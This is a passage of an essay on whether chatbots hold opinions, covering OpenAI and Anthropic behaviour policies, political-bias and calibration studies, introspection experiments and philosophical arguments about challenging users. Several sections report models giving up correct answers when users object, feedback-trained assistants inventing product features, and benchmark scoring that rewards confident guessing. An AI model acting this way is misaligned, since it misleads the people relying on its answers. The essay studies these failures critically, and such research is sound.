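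OpenAI began to publish its policy on such matters in May 2024, when *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft of the Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its models to behave. Its default behaviours included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user asks about the flat Earth, and the model replies that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists that it is flat, the model ideally responds that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI considered it worse for the model to refuse to agree and call the claim a misconception. Under this policy, the model might mention the research to the parent once, then drop the subject if the parent objected. OpenAI asked for comments on the principle because it could reinforce misinformation.

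Later versions gave models more room to speak plainly. In a February 2025 update, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, provided that the model promoted no particular agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The model can adapt its tone to a user's apparent preferences without being told to, but it should not change its account of the facts to suit them.

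The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, one of them honesty and transparency. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it kept the requirement to approach questions objectively. Users can still ask for a particular perspective. In an example reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply sets out what supporters and critics think of the decision, and the bad one attacks the court's conservative majority.

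These rules concern balance and accuracy, so a model can follow all of them without claiming to have no opinions. OpenAI has not generally wanted its models to deny having minds either. In June 2025, Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote that a model asked whether it was conscious should acknowledge that the question is complex, but that in practice OpenAI's models often just said no. Until the October revision, the Model Spec also included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which would make little sense for a model with no attitudes.

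Anthropic goes further in treating its model as something with views. It published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) for its general-purpose Claude models in January 2026. As of June, the document asked Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to express its beliefs with exactly as much confidence as it has. If Claude met this standard, it could not sincerely correct the parent without believing the correction. The sincerity premise is therefore close to company policy, although Anthropic applies it to honesty and not to what counts as a challenge.

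The rule covers only sincere assertions, which are claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. An assertion is performative when both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's views. If the parent asks for the best case for learning styles, Claude can write it without lying. Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as by explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. The user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot.

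Claude can withhold an opinion and still be honest. Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people that doing so might make public opinion more uniform. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic compares its role on contested political questions to that of a judge or a civil servant, and allows it to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 disclaimer. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". It would be worse for a chatbot to have a view on homework and deny it than to be vague about it.

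None of this shows that Claude has beliefs, because a company can train a model to speak as if it has beliefs or as if it has none. Anthropic says it uses words normally reserved for humans partly because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts, and it remains uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness.

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. In its main test, a model answered prompts designed to test a developer's written policy, and a model from the same developer judged whether the answers complied. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's policy 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting a range of political opinions. A judge from the same developer may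 make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, so the true figures could be lower. OpenAI says a model might depart from its policy because, among other reasons, training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong lesson. An old disclaimer could therefore persist for some time after the policy has changed. It could also return through pretraining, because the web now contains many transcripts in which chatbots say they have no opinions.

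### What models express anyway

In the 2023 test in International Policy Digest, the two chatbots were then asked for the opinions they had denied having. They were given 22 statements, ten times in each of 20 languages, and had to choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". ChatGPT answered every time. It gave the same answer all ten times to only 10 of the statements in English, 16 in Spanish and none in Bengali. Its Bengali replies to the statement that Joe Biden is a dictator covered all five options. Bard answered in only eight of the languages. In Chinese it denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator, but in English it agreed that he is.

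This is poor evidence of stable opinions. Some of ChatGPT's answers were steady within a language, such as its strong disagreement in English that homosexuality is a disease. On other statements, it may have had nothing like a view until the questionnaire required one. People sometimes invent opinions for pollsters too, but few change their answer about whether the president is a dictator when they switch languages, as ChatGPT did.

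In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that the opinions a language model gives depend on how it is asked. Many researchers had measured models' politics with the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Models often avoided choosing, so researchers added instructions that forced them to. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they weren't forced, and that their answers also varied with the exact wording of the instruction. The views they expressed often changed again when they could write freely about the same statements. A forced answer therefore tells us little about what the parent would read in an ordinary conversation.

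In 2025, Röttger and a different group of colleagues tested models with more realistic requests. They built about 2.5 million prompts by combining 212 political issues with templates for ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post, and took both from real conversations with chatbots. Models leaned consistently towards one side on many of the issues, and models from different companies leaned in similar ways. On the issues where the researchers could compare the models with American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. A model can therefore favour one side in a blog post even when the user hasn't asked for its opinion.

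In October 2025, OpenAI published a measurement of political bias in its models. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with several versions of each question, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five faults, including personal political expression (presenting a political opinion as the answering model's own), covering one side more fully than the other, and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies in real use showed any political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure does not show how often political answers are biased.

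Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with pairs of prompts, such as one asking for an argument in favour of a Republican health care policy and another asking for an argument in favour of the Democratic one. A Claude model then checked whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. We should be careful with small differences, because Anthropic designed and graded a test that included its own model.

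In an independent study from the same year, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The respondents thought most of the models leaned left, and Democrats tended to agree with Republicans about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. A correct answer can seem slanted if it happens to suit one party. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a model trained to be objective will seem objective to its users.

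These studies don't measure whether a model has opinions. A teacher with strong political views can teach both sides fairly, so an even-handed model might still have views that it keeps out of its answers. A model might also lean left because the text and human ratings in its training did, without having anything a representationalist would call a belief. But the studies do undermine the suggestion that if a model says it has no opinions, its answers will favour nobody.

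Models also express values in non-political conversations. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations that called for subjective judgement and found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. These included practical values, such as clarity and professionalism, and ethical ones, such as honesty and harm prevention. Claude usually supported the user's values and often repeated them. It strongly resisted the user in about 3% of the conversations, typically when the user asked for something that broke Anthropic's rules.

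A value in this sense is much less than an opinion. A chatbot that suggests a simpler timetable so that the daughter has time to rest is treating rest as worth having, but it hasn't taken a position on homework. Still, it is hard to give practical advice without treating some things as worth having. The mirroring also makes it harder to claim that these values are Claude's own, since Claude may agree with someone who praises discipline in one conversation and spontaneity in the next. Michael Hilton, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the study revealed more about people than about the model, because the model had learned from so many people's views.

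### Whether a trained denial is evidence

When a friend says she has no opinion on homework, we usually believe her because she would probably have said something else if she had one. A chatbot's denial is evidence only to the extent that the chatbot would also have answered differently if it had an opinion. Post-training may have taught it to deny having opinions even if it has them.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a chatbot has opinions, and that post-training makes it deny this 95% of the time whether it has any or not. The denial is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem the user should still think the chance is 40%. If a chatbot with opinions would deny them only half the time, while one without them would still do so 95% of the time, the denial should lower the user's estimate to about 26%.

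The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that claims to have feelings or says it is unsure about its own nature. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an Anthropic system card (a report on the testing of a model) on Claude's habit of remarking that it doesn't know what it is. Anthropic studied these remarks with influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to an output. The functions often pointed to data about Claude's character, especially data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic found this unsurprising, since it trains Claude on the constitution. It also thought some of the remarks were "overly performative" and said it would like to avoid training the model directly to make them.

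Training doesn't always make a self-description worthless, however. Children learn from adults to say "I'm hungry", and they mostly say it when they are. The value of a self-description depends on whether training left some connection between it and the state it describes. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky choices without giving them any text that described such preferences. When the researchers then asked the models about themselves, the models described themselves as more inclined to take risks, which matched the change in their behaviour.

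This could happen without introspection if training made the model generally write in the voice of a bold character. To look for introspection, researchers test whether a model can report facts about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same record of them. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it was using information beyond the record. But it had this advantage only on simple tasks, not when the models had to predict features of longer pieces of writing.

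In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models and found no evidence that they introspect about their knowledge of grammar. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it with the model's answer when asked which was better. If the models were introspecting, each one's answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The models gave sensible answers about grammar, but apparently drew on general knowledge rather than their own states.

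Later that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect a change he made to their internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the thought and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing. It sometimes reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so in those cases it wasn't just inferring the injection from its own text.

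Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a chatbot means what it says. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though the model had replied with it, and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. It seems to have checked the word against a record of its earlier states, though it made up the reason.

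The results are compatible, since they concern different models and different kinds of state, and Binder's models, unlike Song's, had been trained to predict themselves. Together they suggest that models have unreliable access to some of their states, in narrow circumstances. None of the experiments asked a model whether it had an opinion and then checked the answer. A belief about learning styles would probably also be harder for a model to detect than a strong artificial signal in the middle of an unrelated conversation.

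An October 2025 experiment by Cameron Berg and colleagues bears more directly on denials. They prompted models to attend to their own processing, and the models then often claimed to have experiences. Llama 3.3 70B made this claim more often when they weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play, and mostly denied having experiences when they strengthened those features. One explanation is that the denials are a role the model has learned to play. But the features may also do other things, and a model that is playing a role less may simply be imitating the people in its training data, who do have experiences.

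A parent would therefore learn little by asking the chatbot whether it had a view on homework. They could instead open several new conversations, ask for help writing to the school in favour of homework in some and against it in others, and see whether the advice kept favouring the same side.

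## Is a generated opinion more than a confident assertion?

A chatbot can write "Matching does not improve results" and "Primary schools should keep homework" in the same firm tone. People also firmly state views they don't hold, like a dinner guest who calls a film overrated and praises it an hour later. To judge whether someone holds a view, we look at whether they are surer when they are more likely to be right (calibration), keep the view when nothing relevant has changed (stability), and change it when they meet a good reason (revision).

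People fall short on all of these, so a model doesn't need a perfect record, but it does need some record of success. Even an opinion in Dennett's sense, a commitment to the truth of a sentence, requires some stability, because someone who abandons the sentence at the first objection was hardly committed to it.

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on some factual questions. Models are worse at keeping their answers stable and revising them when they should, and many have given up right answers just because a user objected. On value questions, such as those about homework, nobody can check calibration in the same way.

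### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about education, says that it is 90% sure of each, and is right about six. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two formulas to measure errors of this kind:

calibration gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

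Here pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower Brier scores are better. In the example, each right claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. The table shows what would happen if the chatbot made the same ten claims with different confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
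|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% for every claim | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for the six right claims, 30% for the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.06 |

A chatbot that states 60% confidence every time reports its overall accuracy correctly, but it doesn't help the parent decide which claims to trust. In the last row, the gap is still zero, but the stated confidence now separates the right claims from the wrong ones.

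The Brier score also gives a speaker no reason to exaggerate. If a claim has probability q of being right and the speaker states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker can reduce the second term only by learning more, but can make the first term zero by stating q.

Language models are overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. Confidence still rose strongly with accuracy. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and most of them were underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so it doesn't fall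 far enough when questions get harder.

They also invented a task whose difficulty they could control exactly. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the model guessed the age at death and estimated the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. When the guess had to be within one year, models were 34% confident on average, but their chance of being right was about 10% according to official life tables. Over the whole task, confidence matched accuracy much more closely in models trained to reason at length (53.5% average confidence, 54.2% average score) than in ordinary chat models (66.5% and 52.8%).

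Some newer models do well even on questions designed to catch them out. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute for each question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question. But knowing more answers also lowers the Brier score, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

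Good calibration on a quiz may not carry over to research. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the models received only the relevant documents, their accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%. When they had to find the evidence among irrelevant files, it ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and they stated about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This is a small study by one author at a company, and some of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. But a chatbot that searches for studies of learning styles is doing a similar task, and it may sound just as sure to the parent when it has missed the important one.

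Most users judge a chatbot's confidence by its wording and never ask for a number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with estimates of the model's internal confidence. One model, QwQ-32B, got 87% of a set of olympiad maths problems right, with an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of very hard expert questions it got only 11% right, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.55, much less than its accuracy did. It is unclear how far the wording misrepresented the model's internal confidence, because three ways of estimating that confidence on the expert questions gave 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82.

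Hedging words also don't reliably indicate a model's confidence across subjects. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models used the same words with substantially different internal confidence on different sets of questions. A parent who has learned how confident a chatbot is when it says "probably" about cooking can't assume it is equally confident when it says "probably" about education research. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the tone or framing of a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence without making that confidence more informative.

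### Why training can reward guessing

A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question should guess if wrong answers lose no points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers put language models in the same position. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

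Developers choose and adjust their models partly by such scores, so they may end up with models that present guesses as facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers think a few extra tests for honesty won't outweigh the many that reward guessing, and want the main tests scored differently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

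Some errors begin earlier, in pretraining. A model can work out how to spell a word from patterns in other words, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a base model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. A model is less likely to make this kind of error about learning styles, because people have written about them so often. But the number of pupils in a little-known experiment on them is more like a birthday, so a chatbot that cites such a figure from memory may well have made it up.

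Tests that count only right answers explain why models guess, but they are a weaker explanation of why models say they are sure, because a guess gets the same mark whether it is stated at 30% or 90% confidence. Human ratings may help explain the stated confidence, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Do these methods measure confidence at all?

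A model's stated confidence of 90% might be well calibrated without expressing a degree of belief, or credence, because the model could produce it by imitating a well-calibrated expert. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have credences but doubt that the usual methods detect them.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that chance affects every reply, so even if the model has a credence, whether it reports that credence is partly luck.

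Researchers can reduce the luck by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. But the counts also depend on settings unrelated to what the model believes, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Suppose that a model asked whether matching helps pupils gives "No" a probability of 80% and "Yes" 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "No" from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. Raising it to 2 reduces the odds to 2:1, or about 67%. If the counts measured a credence, a user could change what the model believed by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street accept that researchers could avoid this problem by using the temperature from the model's training and sampling from all the tokens, but they still see no positive reason why the share of "No" answers should equal the model's confidence.

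Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, without sampling answers. But these are probabilities of tokens, while a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. The probability of "No" leaves out "Nope" and "Not really", which mean much the same. We could add the probabilities of all such words and ignore irrelevant ones like "triangle", but "probably" and "unsure" are relevant too. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into a single degree of belief. The probabilities also change when researchers reword the question.

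The best reply is to treat these numbers as evidence of a credence, not as the credence itself. Doctors can't see an infection directly, so they take a patient's temperature and a blood test, then check whether the results fit together and predict how the patient will do. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict the decisions of strong models is evidence of this kind. A distorted reading can still be useful. In an experiment on changes of mind in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities at a temperature of 3.3, which they had chosen to make confidence match accuracy. A different temperature would have changed the numbers but not their order, and the model was less likely to change answers it had been more confident in.

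Keeling and Street also asked for a mechanism connecting a model's credences with its reports, and later research may have found part of one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that a model computes a confidence while it produces an answer, stores it close to the answer and retrieves it when asked. But the retrieved confidence may not be the model's best estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, in a direction almost unrelated to the one that carried stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this information improved calibration. Keeling and Street were therefore right to distrust a single reported number, but there is now more reason to think that it reflects something like confidence.

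### Keeping an answer and giving it up

If the chatbot holds a view about learning styles, it should keep the view when the parent says "I just don't agree" and hold it less confidently when the parent produces a good experiment against it. A model that changed its answers whenever someone disagreed would be as easy to mislead as to correct, and one that never changed them would learn nothing from its users.

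In the experiment on changes of mind, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. In some trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 20 percentage points, although the model had learned nothing new. This effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The model therefore kept its answer partly because the answer was its own. People also tend to become more confident in a choice after making it.

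The model reacted too strongly to disagreement. For example, if it is 80% sure of its answer, or 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, it should multiply its odds by 3/7, by Bayes' theorem. That leaves it about 63% sure, so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would leave it about 37% sure and make it switch. Over all the trials with opposing advice, the model switched 85% of the time when its answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. It switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, so it did take the quality of the advice into account.

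That advice at least came with a record of accuracy, and an annoyed user offers less than that. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer medical questions and then sent each of them four objections. In order, these expressed mild confusion, repeated the user's view, offered a personal anecdote and expressed doubt about the AI. Some questions asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words, and others asked for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" about a piece of research. The table shows how often three of the models kept their first answer throughout.

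| Model | Diagnoses kept | Answers about research kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 16% |

Changing an answer can be good if the answer was wrong, but on the research questions GPT-5 changed 88% of its right answers and only 68% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models also changed right answers more often than wrong ones, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. Some of these changes were small, since the test counted a move from "yes" to "maybe". All ten models also have successors by now, and the figures may not apply to those. Still, the results show that a model's confident first answer is a poor guide to its answer four messages later. This is a different failure from never questioning the user's assumption.

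Adding an argument to the objection doesn't always help. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues compared several kinds of rebuttal to models' answers about maths and medicine. Bare contradictions were the most effective at getting models to correct wrong answers, while rebuttals that cited supposed sources were the most likely to make them abandon right ones. Citations are usually worth taking seriously, but how seriously depends on the quality of the study. If the parent mentions "a Harvard study" in which matching worked, the chatbot should ask what the researchers did before it changes its advice.

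Models can also fail to lose confidence when they should. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models from different developers. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Their average estimate rose from 73% at the start to 83% at the end, and in 62% of the debates both sides finished above 75%. Only one side can win, so at least one model in each of those debates must have been badly overconfident, regardless of who deserved to win or which side of the motion was true.

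When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64% to 75%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50% but still reached 57%. One possible reason is that each model made its estimate after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. A careful debater would allow for this by expecting the other speech to be about as good. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65%, though their estimates varied much more.

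Prasad and Nguyen tested models from early 2025 or before and assigned them sides to defend. The models' confidence may therefore reflect the effect of arguing a case more than how models treat their own first answers. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's own words make it more confident. But Kumaran's model also gave in too easily to an adviser. A chatbot may be overconfident in an argument it is writing and too quick to give in when a user objects.

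### Is it all bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has a view about what is true and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true or false. A student who fills an exam paper with plausible sentences about a novel they haven't read is bullshitting in this sense, even if some of the sentences are true.

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers made it to produce convincing text and not to describe the world accurately. On this view, the chatbot's reply about learning styles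 is bullshit even if it is true.

This argument may commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because the aim of predicting text doesn't settle what a chatbot does after all its training. A chatbot probably doesn't mind being wrong, but neither does a thermometer, and we don't call a thermometer's readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. So the question is whether a chatbot's statements depend on the facts. If they didn't, its confidence would be unrelated to its accuracy, but Michael and colleagues found that the two are strongly related. A model that gives up right answers more readily than wrong ones when a user complains is much more like the student in the exam.

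In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a "bullshit index" to measure this. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between a model's claims and the probability it assigns to them. An honest speaker's claims follow their beliefs, so r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar also scores close to 0, because their claims reliably contradict their beliefs. The index is close to 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated, which is Frankfurt's case of indifference.

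Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised the index. For example, shopping assistants became more likely to tell customers that a product had a feature they wanted when the assistants had no information about it. Liang and colleagues estimated a model's belief from its output probabilities, so Keeling and Street's doubts apply. But the method was the same before and after training, and a fault that affected both measurements equally would not explain the increase.

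The charge of bullshit fits some chatbot replies well, but not all of them. A chatbot that objects to learning styles because its training favours well-supported claims is not indifferent to the truth in any way that matters to the parent. But it is bullshitting if the parent gets annoyed and it then agrees that their daughter must be an exception.

### What can we ask of an opinion about homework?

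To calculate a Brier score, we have to mark each claim as right or wrong. We can't do this for "Primary schools should keep homework" because, even if the question has a correct answer, people have no agreed way to find it. Studies of confidence usually avoid such questions, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists subjective advice among the things its tests of factual accuracy don't cover. It is also unclear what a chatbot's 80% confidence that schools should keep homework would mean. The doubt could be about how much homework helps children learn, or about how much weight to give children's free time.

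The chatbot can still give a calibrated answer to the factual part. If it cites an estimate of how much homework helps, it should also mention the weaknesses of the studies behind that estimate. If it gets this wrong, its opinion is badly supported, whatever its values are.

We can check the rest for consistency, much as Prasad and Nguyen did with the debates. If the chatbot tells a parent who likes homework that the school should probably keep it, but tells a parent who resents homework that the same school should probably abolish it, at most one of these answers can be its view.

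The chatbot should also accept what follows from its reasons. If it opposes homework because young children need free time, it should have some doubts about compulsory Saturday lessons or be able to explain the difference. It should be able to tell the parent what would count against its view. For instance, it might say it would reconsider if abolishing homework hurt children from poorer families the most. If the parent then showed it good evidence of this, its view should shift. If the parent complained that homework ruins Sunday evenings, the chatbot could reasonably give that some weight the first time, but hearing it repeated should not change its view.

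Someone can pass all these tests and still have bad values. Nowacka and Kazimierczyk, who took opposite sides over homework in Poland, might both pass and still disagree.

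## Does a challenge need a challenger who believes it?

The sincerity premise treats challenging as a single activity that always requires a conflicting view. But the chatbot could challenge the parent's plan for visual revision in several ways:

- It could ask a question: "How did she revise for the last test that went well?"
- It could expose an assumption: "You are taking it for granted that she learns most from the methods she likes best."
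- It could give a counterargument: "She also has to learn French pronunciation, and a diagram can't teach her that, so the best method must depend partly on the subject."
- It could report evidence: "Good experiments have not found that matching improves results."
- It could simply disagree: "I have read your plan, and I don't think it will work."

The parent can answer the question without knowing who asked it, so these challenges would be just as good from a source that has no beliefs. The parent can reread their message to see whether they made the assumption, and they can think about French pronunciation for themselves.

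The chatbot's report of evidence is testimony, so the parent has to take its word for it. A fortune cookie that mentioned experiments on learning styles would give the parent no reason to think anyone had run them. The chatbot can make the parent less dependent on its word by naming a study they can look up. If it simply disagrees, the parent has only its judgement to go on.

Many replies mix argument with testimony. The chatbot might explain that a fair test must assign learners to teaching methods at random, then add that fair tests have found no benefit. The parent can work out the first point alone, but must either trust the chatbot on the second or check it.

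### Challengers without a view of their own

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often says that he doesn't know the answer to his own question. In the *Laches*, he asks the general Laches what courage is. Laches replies that a courageous man stays at his post and fights. Socrates reminds him of the Spartans at Plataea, who ran from the Persians, then turned and beat them, and Laches has to try another definition.

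The objection works because Laches himself thinks the Spartans were brave. Socrates only needs to be able to notice that two of Laches's opinions conflict, which doesn't require a theory of courage. But he usually expects the person answering to be sincere. If Laches had said whatever sounded impressive, a contradiction in his answers would have revealed nothing about what he thought.

A chatbot could use the same method. It might ask how the daughter learned the songs she knows by heart, and the parent might answer that she sings along to the radio. The parent has then supplied some evidence against their own claim that she learns best from pictures. The chatbot needs some skill to choose a question like this, since "Are you sure?" could be asked about any plan and gives the parent little to think about. But it needn't believe that the plan will fail, just as a tutor who agrees with an essay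 can still ask about its weakest paragraph.

Devil's advocates go further and argue for a conclusion. The Catholic Church used to appoint an official to argue against making a candidate a saint, and he could do the job well while privately admiring the candidate.

A book can challenge readers long after its author has died and no longer holds any beliefs. It can do so even if we don't know whether the author believed its arguments when writing them. David Hume wrote his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* as a conversation between three characters, and scholars still disagree about which of them, if any, speaks for him. A religious reader can find the sceptical character's arguments troubling without settling that question.

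The sincerity premise is therefore false as a general claim. A chatbot with no beliefs could still ask the parent a hard question, point out an assumption or present a good argument, and any of these would be a real challenge to the parent's view.

### Mill's demand for sincere opponents

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question don't know even that side well. He thought they should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers, who present the arguments in their own way and attach a refutation.

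Mill wanted sincere opponents because he thought they would present the arguments in their most persuasive form. But in the same chapter he says that if an important truth has no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He also praises Socratic questioning for showing people that they don't understand their own opinions. So for Mill, a believer is usually the best source of a strong argument but not the only one.

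Mill was probably right about people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a study of AI opponents for trainee designers, cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for things they didn't believe and raised weak or superficial objections. A language model may not have this difficulty, because it can write a fluent case for almost any position on request.

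A chatbot can also present an objection together with a reply to it, as Mill's teachers did. One tuned to please users might tell the parent, "Some researchers question learning styles, but every child is different, and you know your daughter best." This mentions the objection and dismisses it in the same sentence. The parent would do better to ask for the strongest case against the plan, without a reply, and then look for a reply themselves.

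### Genuine and assigned dissent

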